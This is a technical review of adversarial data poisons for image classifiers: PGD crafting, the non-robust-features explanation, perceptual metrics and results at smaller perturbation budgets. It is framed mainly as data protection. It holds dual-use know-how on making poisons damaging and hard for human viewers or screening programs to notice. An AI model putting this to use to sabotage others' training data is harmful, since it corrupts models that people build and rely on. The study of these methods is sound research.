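# Hiding adversarial poisons: perceptual limits, low-frequency patterns and smaller norm budgets

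## What is an adversarial poison, and from whom must it be hidden?

Developers train image classifiers on large collections of labelled pictures, many of them gathered from the web without being checked individually. A poisoner can therefore alter training data so that any model trained on it misbehaves. Availability poisoning makes the trained model do badly on clean test data in general, while other poisons target a single chosen image or plant a hidden trigger. An adversarial poison is an availability poison made from adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person notices little or nothing, although a trained network misclassifies them. The poisoner puts these images, under their original labels, into the training set of a future model rather than using them to attack a finished one.

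*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) describes two parties, a poisoner and a victim. The poisoner can change the training images but does not know the victim's network design, starting weights or training routine. The victim trains a network from scratch on the altered images. The lower that network's accuracy on clean test images, the stronger the poison.

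Much of this work aims to protect data, although the word "poison" suggests sabotage. Competitors can scrape the photographs that a social media company's users share publicly and train on them. In *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) proposed that the company alter the photographs before release so that a competitor's model learns little from them. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) considered an individual user who uploads a selfie and does not want it in a commercial training set. Their method is an error-minimizing poison, which lowers the training loss so that the network learns the alteration instead of the content. Researchers now use "unlearnable examples" for any availability poison used to protect data. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey such uses and reverse the usual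 roles, calling the owner who perturbs the data the "protector" and whoever trains on it without permission the "adversary".

Experiments usually poison the whole training set because an owner who releases a collection can alter all of it, and because poisoning only part of it does little harm. Fowl and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned images from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. A network trained on only a clean tenth of the images reached 82.30% test accuracy, and one trained with poisoned images as the other nine tenths reached 85.34%. When half the set was clean, accuracy was 92.48% without the poisoned half and 92.20% with it. A saboteur who controls only part of a scraped dataset can therefore do little damage with this method. It may still satisfy a data owner, because it achieves the aim of making the owner's images nearly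 worthless for training.

Altering every picture in a few classes can also be enough to protect those classes. In a face recognition test, the same researchers altered the training photographs of 50 people and left those of 10,525 others unchanged. Accuracy on the protected people fell from 86% to 8%.

### The objective and the shortcut

Written out, the poisoner's problem has two levels. Let $x_i$ be a training image with label $y_i$, and $\delta_i$ its perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. $F$ is the network, $\theta$ its weights, and $L$ the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The poisoner wants

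$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i).$$

The lower line is the victim's training run, which finds weights that fit the poisoned images. The upper line maximizes the loss of those weights on clean images from the distribution $D$. $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, usually those within the norm budget ε. With ε = 8/255, each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

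For a simple model such as a support vector machine, a poisoner can solve the lower line exactly. For a deep network this is hopeless, since a single improvement to the perturbations would require differentiating through the victim's entire training run. Fowl and colleagues took a shortcut and removed the victim from the problem:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^{*}),\,y_i).$$

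Here $\theta^{*}$ stands for the weights of a crafting model, which the poisoner trains on clean data and then freezes. The poisoner then makes an ordinary adversarial example from each training image. The perturbations no longer depend on one another, so a company can process uploads as they arrive.

A variant gives the class-targeted poison. Instead of raising the loss on the true label, the poisoner lowers the loss on a wrong one:

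$$\min_{\delta \in S} \sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^{*}),\,g(y_i)),$$

where $g$ assigns every class a different class as its target. For CIFAR-10 the researchers moved each class three places along the list, which sent cats to frogs and frogs to trucks.

Neither formula includes the network that the victim will train, and neither guarantees that that network will fail on clean images. Experiments show that it does.

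### One step of projected gradient descent

Fowl and colleagues computed their perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD), the procedure that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack available to someone who uses only gradients. One step reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta^{*}, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

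The poisoner feeds the current version of the image, $x^t$, to the crafting model and computes the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the loss, and how steeply the loss rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so nearly every value moves up or down by the same small amount α. (For a class-targeted poison, the loss refers to the target class and the poisoner subtracts the step.) The projection Π then returns the image to the permitted set, which under this kind of norm budget only requires clipping.

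Suppose a colour value starts at 120. With a budget of 8/255, it may end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the gradient points upwards each time and α is 3, the value goes to 123, then 126, then 129, which the projection reduces to 128. It stays there as long as the gradient points up.

Many values end at the edge of their range in this way. Fowl and colleagues used a similar procedure with a different objective in their earlier paper, and observed that most pixels had moved by the maximum amount. Such a poison tends to use its whole budget on every image, even where a smaller change might have been enough.

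Poisons made with more steps lower test accuracy much further. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of full size ε. In the experiments of Fowl and colleagues, a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer convolutional network) trained on FGSM poisons still reached 76.35% test accuracy. Accuracy fell to 16.53% with 50 steps of PGD and to 6.25% with 250. This probably explains why Huang and colleagues, who used 20 steps, had concluded a few months earlier that a separate error-maximizing perturbation for each image could not stop a network from learning.

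### The 2021 baseline and why it works

The standard reference experiment, from 2021, uses CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 as both crafting and victim model, and a budget of 8/255. The victim reached 94.56% accuracy on clean data, 90.52% with random noise in place of a computed perturbation, and 6.25% with the adversarial poison. The class-targeted version gave 7.25%, and the error-minimizing poison of Huang and colleagues gave 19.85%. The earlier paper by Fowl and colleagues reports the same random-noise figure. There, the noise moved every colour value by the full 8 steps and the clean network scored 93.16%, so the noise lowered accuracy by less than three points.

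The 2021 result has broadly held up. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) instead of the 100 used in 2021. They measured an accuracy of 94.45% with clean data, 94.11% with random noise and 11.21% with the adversarial poison. Their own newer poison, which uses a different objective, lowered accuracy to 9.95%.

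A victim with 6.25% accuracy does worse than random guessing among ten classes, which gives 10%. This happens because the perturbation carries features of another class under the original label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) had shown in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image datasets contain "non-robust features", which are patterns that predict the label well but that people do not perceive. A small perturbation can reverse the link between these patterns and the label. When PGD pushes a picture of a cat towards the class "frog", it adds faint patterns that the crafting model uses to recognize frogs, while the label remains "cat". A victim trained on thousands of such pictures learns to associate these patterns with cats, so it classifies clean frogs, which naturally have the same patterns, as cats.

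Several experiments support this account. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images towards randomly chosen classes and relabelled them as those classes, so most of the labels looked wrong to a person. A network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly. When all images of a given class were perturbed towards the same wrong class, accuracy was 43.7%. Fowl and colleagues tried the same relabelling on their poison, and the victim's accuracy rose from 6.25% to between 75% and 79%, depending on the form of the new labels. As a control, they had the crafting model label pictures of house numbers, which contain no animals or vehicles, and training on those gave only 30.19% accuracy. Victims of their class-targeted attack also confused the classes that the attack had paired.

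The victim fitted 99.99% of the poisoned images but classified only 6.16% of their clean originals correctly, so its failure did not come from too little training. The poison was much weaker when Fowl and colleagues crafted it with a model that adversarial training had taught to ignore small perturbations. A ResNet-18 trained on that poison still reached 81.79% accuracy. An adversarially trained model relies much less on non-robust features, so an attack on it adds fewer of them to the images.

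The account may not cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit a weakness in one set of weights and use no features of the data. Such an alteration should be of little use as a poison, because the victim model has different weights and could learn nothing from it.

Zhu and colleagues offer a broader description that also covers error-minimizing and synthetic poisons. They estimated the mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, between a network's internal features for clean and for poisoned images. The estimate was 0.7122 for clean data, 0.6747 for random noise and 0.5871 for the adversarial poison. Across the kinds of poison they tested, a larger drop in mutual information generally went with a larger loss of accuracy (rank correlation 0.78). This description is compatible with the wrong-class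 account but less specific, because it measures the size of the mismatch without identifying which wrong class the victim model will predict.

### Final and peak accuracy

All these accuracies describe the network at the end of training, but a victim can stop sooner. Final test accuracy is the clean accuracy after the last epoch, and peak test accuracy is the highest clean accuracy after any epoch. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 victims for 100 epochs and recorded both.

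| Poison (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class-targeted, 10 PGD steps | 83.43% | 61.84% |
| Class-targeted, 100 PGD steps | 45.02% | 11.59% |
| Class-targeted, 250 PGD steps | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 33.77% | 32.83% |

The network trained on the 250-step poison classified more than half of the clean test images correctly at epoch 8, but was far less accurate by the end of training. Many practitioners use early stopping, which means keeping the version of a network that did best on held-out images. They would recover much of the accuracy without suspecting an attack, provided the held-out images were clean. If the validation set came from the poisoned data, it would carry the same perturbations, and the late, damaged network would probably score best on it.

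The 250-step adversarial poison lowers final accuracy far more than the error-minimizing one, but the error-minimizing one lowers peak accuracy more. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that peak accuracy tends to be lower when a network fits the poison sooner, which suggests that a network that fits a poison slowly learns some real content before it comes to rely on the perturbations. Their table doesn't show whether 100 steps lower peak accuracy more than 250, because they crafted the 100-step poison on a larger network, a ResNet-50. They also describe the 6.25% poison of 2021 as targeted, but Fowl and colleagues list that figure for the untargeted version, so the fair comparison for Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' 8.15% is 7.25%.

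### Spatial frequency

The norm budget limits the size of a perturbation but not its shape. Describing the shape requires spatial frequency, which is how often brightness rises and falls over a given stretch of an image. In a photo of a plain wall with a curtained window to its left, the slow fade from light to dark across the wall is a low frequency. The weave of the curtain, which alternates between light and dark every pixel or two, is a high frequency.

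The discrete cosine transform (DCT) separates the two. It rewrites a row of $N$ pixel values $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$ as a mixture of $N$ cosine waves, and the coefficient

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{N}\left(n+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)k\right]$$

measures how much of wave $k$ the row contains. Wave 0 is flat, wave 1 falls once from one end to the other, and the last wave changes direction at almost every pixel. For a whole image one applies the transform along the rows and then along the columns. The inverse transform rebuilds the image from its coefficients. The JPEG format relies on the DCT, and it saves space largely by storing the fast waves more coarsely.

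Two perturbations of eight neighbouring pixels can both use the full budget of 8/255 at every pixel and still differ in frequency. A grainy one alternates between +8 and −8 from pixel to pixel, while a smooth one is +8 for four pixels and then −8 for four. In the DCT, about four fifths of the grainy perturbation's energy (the sum of its squared values) is in the fastest wave, and about four fifths of the smooth one's is in wave 1.

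A low-pass filter removes the fast waves and keeps the slow ones. A crude version replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its neighbour. This cancels the grainy perturbation and leaves the smooth one intact except at the point where it changes sign. A more exact version computes the DCT, sets every coefficient above a cut-off frequency to zero and inverts the transform. Most of a photograph's content is in the low frequencies, so the filtered picture is softer but still recognizable.

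Conversely, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built a perturbation from low frequencies alone by filling a small block of the corresponding DCT coefficients with random numbers, setting the rest to zero and applying the inverse DCT. They used no crafting model, so the result is a synthetic poison and not an adversarial one.

### A person and a program

A poisoner who wants to go unnoticed faces two observers. One is a person looking at an image, such as the user whose selfie it is or an engineer leafing through a dataset. The other is a program that screens a dataset for signs of tampering, or cleans every image as a matter of routine. Zhang and colleagues write the protector's task as two separate conditions:

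$$d(x,\tilde{x}) \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(g(\tilde{x})) \ne y.$$

The first condition requires the released image $\tilde{x}$ to stay close to the original $x$, for the people who view it. The second requires the unwanted model $F$ to fail to produce its intended output $y$, even after someone applies a manipulation $g$, such as compression or restoration. An image can satisfy either condition without satisfying the other.

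The norm budget is only a proxy for what a human observer can notice. Huang and colleagues assumed that 8/255 was imperceptible, based on earlier research on adversarial examples. Fowl and colleagues called half that budget, 4/255, "almost imperceptible" and acknowledged a trade-off between visual similarity and potency. A person also sees one picture at a time, usually without the original to compare it with.

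A program can compare thousands of images. Suppose a poisoner adds one faint pattern to all 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images of a class. A person looking at a single image may not notice it, but averaging the images blurs their varied contents and leaves the pattern visible. Huang and colleagues warned that class-wise perturbations are easier to expose for this kind of reason. Conversely, a soft shading across a face might look odd to a viewer but pass through a low-pass filter intact. Some screening programs look for outliers, but as Fowl and colleagues pointed out in their earlier paper, when every image in a dataset is poisoned, there is no clean majority for the poisoned images to stand out from.

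Image cleaning and adversarial training can both be applied without first detecting a poison. Zhu and colleagues tested a defence based on image compression against eight kinds of unlearnable example, and it restored accuracy to above 80% for all eight, although the adversarial poison was not among them. In the 2021 experiments of Fowl and colleagues, adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.01% for a model trained on the class-targeted poison. Concealment therefore protects the poison only from victims who do not train this way as a precaution. Many will not, because adversarial training takes much more computation and lowers accuracy on clean data. On ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million larger photographs, Fowl and colleagues report a cited drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50.

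## How visible is a standard adversarial poison?

On ImageNet photographs, a standard adversarial poison changes a typical colour value by about 4 steps out of 255, half of what the usual budget of 8/255 allows. To judge whether a person would notice such a change, researchers have mostly relied on three scores, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, which a program computes from the original and altered images.

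### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change over all $n$ colour values of an image:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\tilde{x}_j - x_j)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}}.$$

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher score means a closer match. √MSE is roughly the typical change in a colour value, in steps out of 255, and halving it adds about 6 dB. If every colour value moves by the full 8 steps, √MSE is 8 and the PSNR is 20·log10(255/8), or about 30.1 dB. The same calculation gives 36.1 dB at 4/255 and 42.1 dB at 2/255. These are the lowest possible scores under each budget, since any value that moves less raises the PSNR.

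PSNR depends only on the average squared change. Adding 8 to every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image makes it slightly brighter and gives 30.1 dB. Adding 8 to a random half of the pixels and subtracting 8 from the rest produces grain, with the same score. Turning a single pixel from black to white also gives 30.1 dB, because 255² averaged over 1,024 pixels is about 8². Most people would overlook the extra brightness but notice a white pixel in a dark area. Meng, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples*, tested a non-adversarial poison that alters one pixel in every image, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 16.53%.

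The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images in small windows. Within a window, let μ be the average brightness, σ² the variance, and $\sigma_{x\tilde{x}}$ the covariance, which is high when the two versions get lighter and darker in the same places. Then

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,\tilde{x}) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\tilde{x}} + C_1)(2\sigma_{x\tilde{x}} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{\tilde{x}}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\tilde{x}}^2 + C_2)}.$$

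The constants keep the fraction stable when the other terms are close to zero. For pixel values from 0 to 255, the usual choices are $C_1 \approx 6.5$ and $C_2 \approx 58.5$. The score for an image is the average over its windows, and a score of 1 means the two versions are identical.

SSIM distinguishes some changes that PSNR scores the same. Adding grain of ±8 to a patch of perfectly plain sky raises its variance from zero to 64. The covariance between the original and altered patches is zero, so the SSIM is 58.5/(64 + 58.5), or about 0.48. The same grain gives an SSIM of about 0.98 on a patch of gravel whose brightness has a standard deviation of 40. Adding 8 to every value in a mid-grey patch changes only its average and gives an SSIM of 0.998.

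As that last figure suggests, shading that changes so slowly that it is nearly constant within each window barely lowers SSIM, even if it is plain to see across the whole picture. Many implementations also convert the image to grey first. An increase of 8 in red and a decrease of 4 in green nearly cancel in that conversion, so a faint colour cast may not lower the score.

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, replaces these hand-made statistics with the features of a trained network:

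$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\tilde{x}) = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\| w_l \odot \big(\hat{f}^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - \hat{f}^{\,l}_{hw}(\tilde{x})\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

LPIPS feeds both images to an image classifier and takes the features $\hat{f}^{\,l}$ at several layers $l$, rescaled to unit length. At each position $(h,w)$ of a layer, it subtracts one image's features from the other's, weights the channels by $w_l$, and squares the result. It then averages over the $H_l \times W_l$ positions and adds up the layers. The weights were fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Identical images score zero, and lower is better.

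LPIPS tends to follow human judgement on the kinds of distortion it was fitted to, but there is less reason to trust it on other kinds. It is also a neural network, so the methods that fool classifiers can fool it too.

### What the published tables report

Meng and colleagues measured PSNR at 8/255 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their own poison uses a neural network to hide a second picture inside each training image. In the table below, the typical change is √MSE, calculated from the PSNR.

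| Poison (ImageNet subset) | Kind | PSNR | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-targeted ("TAP") | adversarial | 35.86 dB | 4.1 steps |
| Deep Hiding, class-wise | hidden picture | 36.25 dB | 3.9 steps |
| EM | error-minimizing | 34.17 dB | 5.0 steps |
| REM | error-minimizing, hardened against adversarial training | 33.96 dB | 5.1 steps |
| LSP | synthetic | 23.59 dB | 16.9 steps |

The adversarial poison in this comparison was potent. A ResNet-18 reached 63.93% accuracy when trained on the clean subset and 7.96% when trained on the poisoned version.

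Most colour values in a typical image can't have changed by the maximum of 8 steps, because the typical change (√MSE) is only 4.1. In Fowl and colleagues' earlier experiment, most pixels did change by the maximum. If a share $p$ of the values changed by 8 and the rest stayed the same, √MSE would be $8\sqrt{p}$, so at most about 26% of the values can have used the full budget. Random noise spread evenly between −8 and +8 would have a PSNR of about 34.8 dB, a decibel worse than the poison. The gradient presumably changed direction often enough during crafting to keep many values near where they started.

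Meng and colleagues say Deep Hiding has a higher PSNR because it adapts the change to each picture, while other methods spread theirs evenly. Its lead over the adversarial poison is 0.39 dB, or less than a fifth of a step. PSNR also can't test this explanation, because it depends on the size of the change and not on where in the picture the change falls.

All three scores are available for CIFAR-10, but not for the adversarial poison. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) averaged them over 100 images for six poisons at a nominal budget of 8/255. EMN is the error-minimizing poison of Huang and colleagues, and LSP is a synthetic poison. TUE, GUE and PUE are later unlearnable examples. FUSE, the paper's new method, spreads its perturbation across all spatial frequencies.

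| Poison (CIFAR-10) | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | MSE (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMN | 38.71 dB | 0.9916 | 0.0311 | 0.000153 |
| LSP | 34.94 dB | 0.9925 | 0.0252 | 0.000284 |
| TUE | 35.22 dB | 0.9937 | 0.0418 | 0.000301 |
| GUE | 39.21 dB | 0.9960 | 0.0388 | 0.000170 |
| PUE | 37.50 dB | 0.9940 | 0.0485 | 0.000293 |
| FUSE | 39.35 dB | 0.9923 | 0.0163 | 0.000166 |

The ranking of the poisons depends on the metric. PUE has the second-best SSIM and the worst LPIPS, while LSP has the worst PSNR and the second-best LPIPS. Even PSNR and MSE, which are the same quantity on different scales, give different best methods. This is because the scores are averaged over images, and a few images with very small errors can raise the mean PSNR a good deal while hardly changing the mean MSE.

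The two tables also cannot be merged to estimate where the adversarial poison would rank on CIFAR-10, because their images and implementations differ. Both groups report a budget of 8/255, but the error-minimizing poison scores 38.71 dB in one table and 34.17 dB in the other, which correspond to typical changes of 3 and 5 steps.

### The rule of 30 dB and 0.95

In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) compared the PSNR and SSIM of ten poisons, including the class-targeted adversarial one. They describe a PSNR above 30 dB and an SSIM above 0.95 as widely accepted signs of a high-quality image, but cite no source for these thresholds. They conclude that nearly all the methods fall well within this range and that only one, CUDA, is noticeably visible. CUDA filters the images of each class with a random convolution and has no fixed budget.

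Every poison with a budget of 8/255 passes the PSNR half of the rule, because even one that shifts every value by the maximum scores 30.07 dB. Liu and colleagues' poison, computed with a linear classifier, scores 30.2 dB, which means it typically changes a value by 7.9 of the 8 allowed steps. Its SSIM is 0.95, so both scores are very close to their thresholds. NTGA, a poison computed with a mathematical approximation of very wide networks, has the same PSNR and an SSIM of 0.98. CUDA has a PSNR of 18.8 dB and an SSIM of 0.80.

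Whether an image passes the SSIM half depends heavily on what it shows. With the full-budget grain described above, gravel scores 0.98 and plain sky 0.48, so a photograph of both drops below 0.95 once about 6% of it is perfectly flat. Real skies contain some noise and would score higher than 0.48, but they would still lower the photograph's score. A set of images can also pass the PSNR half and fail the SSIM half. *Adversarial Example Soups* (2024), which combines several adversarial versions of an image into one to attack classifiers that are already trained, reports a variant with a PSNR of 32.2 dB and an SSIM of 0.857.

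A deeper problem with using the rule for concealment is that a good picture is not the same as one that looks unaltered. PSNR and SSIM are standard in image restoration. *HDN* (2024), for example, uses them to judge corrected scans of the human brain, where a high score means the correction is close to the target. Someone looking through a scraped dataset has no target to compare with. Some scores need no original, and *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) reports two of them for CUDA and for its own poison, IRP, on 100 ImageNet classes.

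| Score (ImageNet-100) | Clean | IRP | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM (higher is closer) | – | 0.775 | 0.561 |
| LPIPS (lower is closer) | – | 0.142 | 0.272 |
| CLIP-IQA, no original needed (higher is better) | 0.787 | 0.706 | 0.528 |
| BRISQUE, no original needed (lower is better) | 16.6 | 17.3 | 29.6 |

IRP misses the 0.95 threshold by a wide margin. It scores almost the same as the clean images on BRISQUE, which measures whether an image has the statistics of a natural photograph, though it scores worse on CLIP-IQA. A poisoned image could therefore differ a lot from the original and still raise little suspicion in someone who has never seen the original. A tiny change can also raise suspicion if it falls where nothing in the picture hides it.

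### Why equal budgets can look different

A faint pattern is easier to see on a plain surface than among other patterns, an effect known as masking. A norm budget doesn't adjust for this, and allows the same 8 steps of change on a cheek as on a hedge. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) uses masking in an attack that mainly changes the busy parts of a picture. It also disputes the common claim that adversarial examples are imperceptible, and describes visible artefacts when an attack has to fool a robust network reliably.

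A pattern's visibility also depends on its coarseness. Vision scientists use stripes of different widths to measure contrast sensitivity, which is how faint a contrast a person can detect. They describe the stripes in cycles per degree, where one degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. Sensitivity is highest at roughly two to five cycles per degree. It falls off for broader patterns and very steeply for finer ones.

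The visibility of a poison therefore depends on the screen and the viewing distance. On an ordinary monitor at 60 cm, one degree of visual angle covers about 40 pixels. Grain that alternates from pixel to pixel has 20 cycles per degree, which is hard to see at low contrast. A CIFAR-10 image at that scale is less than a centimetre wide, too small to see much in. If a researcher enlarges it eightfold for a paper, the same grain drops to 2.5 cycles per degree, close to where the eye is most sensitive. Enlarging the image changes neither the perturbation nor any score computed on the original pixels.

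The visibility of a change also depends on its colour channel. In the usual conversion to grey, green counts for 59% of the brightness and blue for 11%, so a change of 8 steps alters the grey value by 4.7 in the green channel and by 0.9 in the blue. People also see fine detail less well in colour than in brightness, which is why JPEG files usually store colour at a lower resolution. A poisoner could concentrate the changes in the blue channel, but the standard budget gives no reason to do so because it applies the same limit to all three channels.

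Several synthetic poisons limit the Euclidean norm (the root of the summed squared changes) instead of the largest single change, so the same limit makes a fainter poison on a larger image. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual limit for LSP is a norm of 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this allows a typical change of 4.6 steps and gives a PSNR of 34.9 dB, almost exactly the figure that Cai and colleagues report. On a 224 × 224 photograph, which has 150,528 values, the typical change falls to 0.7 of a step and the PSNR rises to 51.8 dB. Meng and colleagues measured 23.59 dB for LSP on such photographs, which is possible only if the poison had a far larger budget there. The limit of 8/255 on the largest single change does not depend on image size, but a larger photograph shows larger smooth areas, where a change of 8 steps is easier to see.

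Measurements on real attacks confirm that neither the budget nor any single similarity score determines how visible a change is. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares two versions of an attack on detectors of AI-generated images. At the same budget, both versions had an SSIM of about 0.96, enough to pass the rule of thumb. Their LPIPS scores were about 0.24 and 0.38, and the paper describes the second version as more apparent to the eye. LPIPS did better than SSIM here, but it was misleading for JPEG compression in the same experiment, which scored lower (closer to the original) despite introducing significant artefacts. A poisoner who reports only the most favourable score can therefore make a visible change seem mild.

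### Evidence from human viewers

Only a test on people can show whether they notice a poison, and some studies of related attacks have run one. The clearest result concerns a backdoor poison, the kind that plants a hidden trigger. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), annotators looked at groups of five images, were told that one might carry a hidden pattern, and had to pick it out. They chose wrongly in nearly 80% of the groups on all three datasets, about the same as guessing. Each dataset supplied only 200 groups, so the rate is uncertain by about five or six percentage points either way, and the study could have missed a small advantage over guessing.

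The result does not apply to adversarial poisons, because the perturbations are different and a fully poisoned collection gives the viewer no clean images for comparison. *Hide and Seek* (2022) tried to account for such differences in what an inspector knows, and ran three user studies. The strongest inspector it considers is the owner of an original dataset who checks for poisoned images. One questionnaire asked whether the two images in a pair looked identical, and a tenth of the pairs were identical to catch careless answers. Another gave participants 20 other images from the same dataset for reference.

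A convincing test would need many viewers. *How Real Is Real?* (2024) proposes a human study for evaluating adversarial examples made without a norm budget. Participants pass checks for colour vision and comprehension, then use a slider to rate how strongly an image seems modified. The design requires at least 600 people for each combination of attack and model, while the entire study in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* had 35 participants.

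The two comparisons that score the adversarial poison include no such test. Meng and colleagues use sample pictures as their subjective evaluation and PSNR as their objective one, and Liu and colleagues also print samples beside their scores. Papers on other unlearnable examples commonly rely on samples too. For example, *When Priors Backfire* (2026) concludes from a page of its own pictures that its perturbations are imperceptible "to human observers".

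In these comparisons, "imperceptible" rests on proxy scores and on a convention about the budget that has little support. Liu and colleagues write that 8/255 is commonly considered imperceptible and cite Huang and colleagues, who also assumed it. Some research on attacks against finished models conflicts with the convention. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked people to judge whether photographs of birds, 224 pixels on a side, had been perturbed. Before the test, it showed each participant one clean picture and one "highly perturbed" picture, which had a budget of 8/255.

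## How much damage is lost when the norm budget is tightened?

A poisoner who worries that a change of 8/255 is visible can simply allow less change. Fowl and colleagues tried this in 2021 by crafting their poisons at 4/255 as well, a budget at which the PSNR cannot fall below 36.1 dB. One way to measure the cost is the share of the accuracy drop that survives the halving:

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{4/255}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{8/255}},$$

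where $A$ is final test accuracy. For example, the untargeted poison lowered a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25% at 8/255, a drop of 88.3 points. At 4/255 accuracy was 40.14%, a drop of 54.4 points, so about 62% of the damage survived. The table gives the same calculation for the other victims, with a ResNet-18 as the crafting model throughout.

| Victim | Clean | Untargeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Surviving share | Class-targeted, 4/255 | Class-targeted, 8/255 | Surviving share |
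|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 92.24% | 52.97% | 10.98% | 48% | 28.49% | 7.03% | 75% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.56% | 40.14% | 6.25% | 62% | 23.79% | 7.25% | 81% |
| GoogLeNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.68% | 41.06% | 7.03% | 61% | 23.05% | 7.08% | 82% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 94.90% | 42.91% | 7.16% | 59% | 20.90% | 6.22% | 83% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 92.31% | 33.99% | 6.11% | 68% | 20.53% | 7.15% | 84% |
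| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 66.56% | 45.07% | 36.63% | 72% | 3.57% | 1.45% | 97% |

At 8/255 the two kinds of poison look equally strong on CIFAR-10, and the untargeted one even has a small lead on ResNet-18. At 4/255 the class-targeted poison is clearly better, by 13 to 24 points depending on the victim. The larger budget hides this difference because accuracy can barely fall any further. This floor also makes the share of damage that survives a smaller budget look slightly too high, because if a poison already does its full damage at 6/255, cutting the budget from 8/255 to 6/255 loses nothing.

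Fowl and colleagues write that their poisons more than halve the test accuracy of CIFAR-10 models even under very tight limits. That holds for four of the five CIFAR-10 victim models in the table, but VGG19 kept 57% of its clean accuracy against the untargeted poison at 4/255. All five are convolutional networks. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, trained a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on an adversarial poison at 8/255, and it still reached 64.15% accuracy. A ViT that Cai and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10 reached only 72.34%, so the poison may have done rather little damage to the transformer even at the full budget.

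The damage also depends on how the poison is crafted, not just on the budget. At 8/255, Fowl and colleagues replaced the usual loss with the one from the Carlini-Wagner attack, a standard method for making adversarial examples, and a ResNet-18 victim reached 48.40% accuracy. When they used an attack that distorts the crafting model's internal features, the victim reached 83.26%. A class-targeted poison does far more harm than either at half the budget.

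### Why the class-targeted poison loses so little on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the class-targeted poison at 4/255 cuts the victim's accuracy to 3.57%, while the untargeted poison cuts it only to 36.63% at twice the budget. Fowl and colleagues offer a hypothesis for this gap. An untargeted attack pushes each image towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, and they found that such attacks can push most images into relatively few of the 1,000 classes. Traces of the same wrong class then appear under many labels, and the victim doesn't learn to use them because they don't help it tell those labels apart. A class-targeted poison gives every label its own wrong class, so the victim can use the perturbation to fit the training set.

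Their observations on stability fit this idea. Some untargeted poisons did much worse than others, apparently depending on the random perturbation the attack started from, and the published untargeted figures come from one of the better sets. The usual gap between targeted and untargeted poisons is therefore probably wider than the table shows.

The hypothesis explains why the class-targeted poison is stronger, but not why halving its budget reduces the damage by only 3%. Part of the reason must be that an accuracy of 1.45% leaves little room for further harm. Image size may matter too. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 limits a CIFAR-10 perturbation to a Euclidean norm of 1.7, while 4/255 on a 224 × 224 photograph allows 6.1. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the untargeted poison had the same limit and did much less damage.

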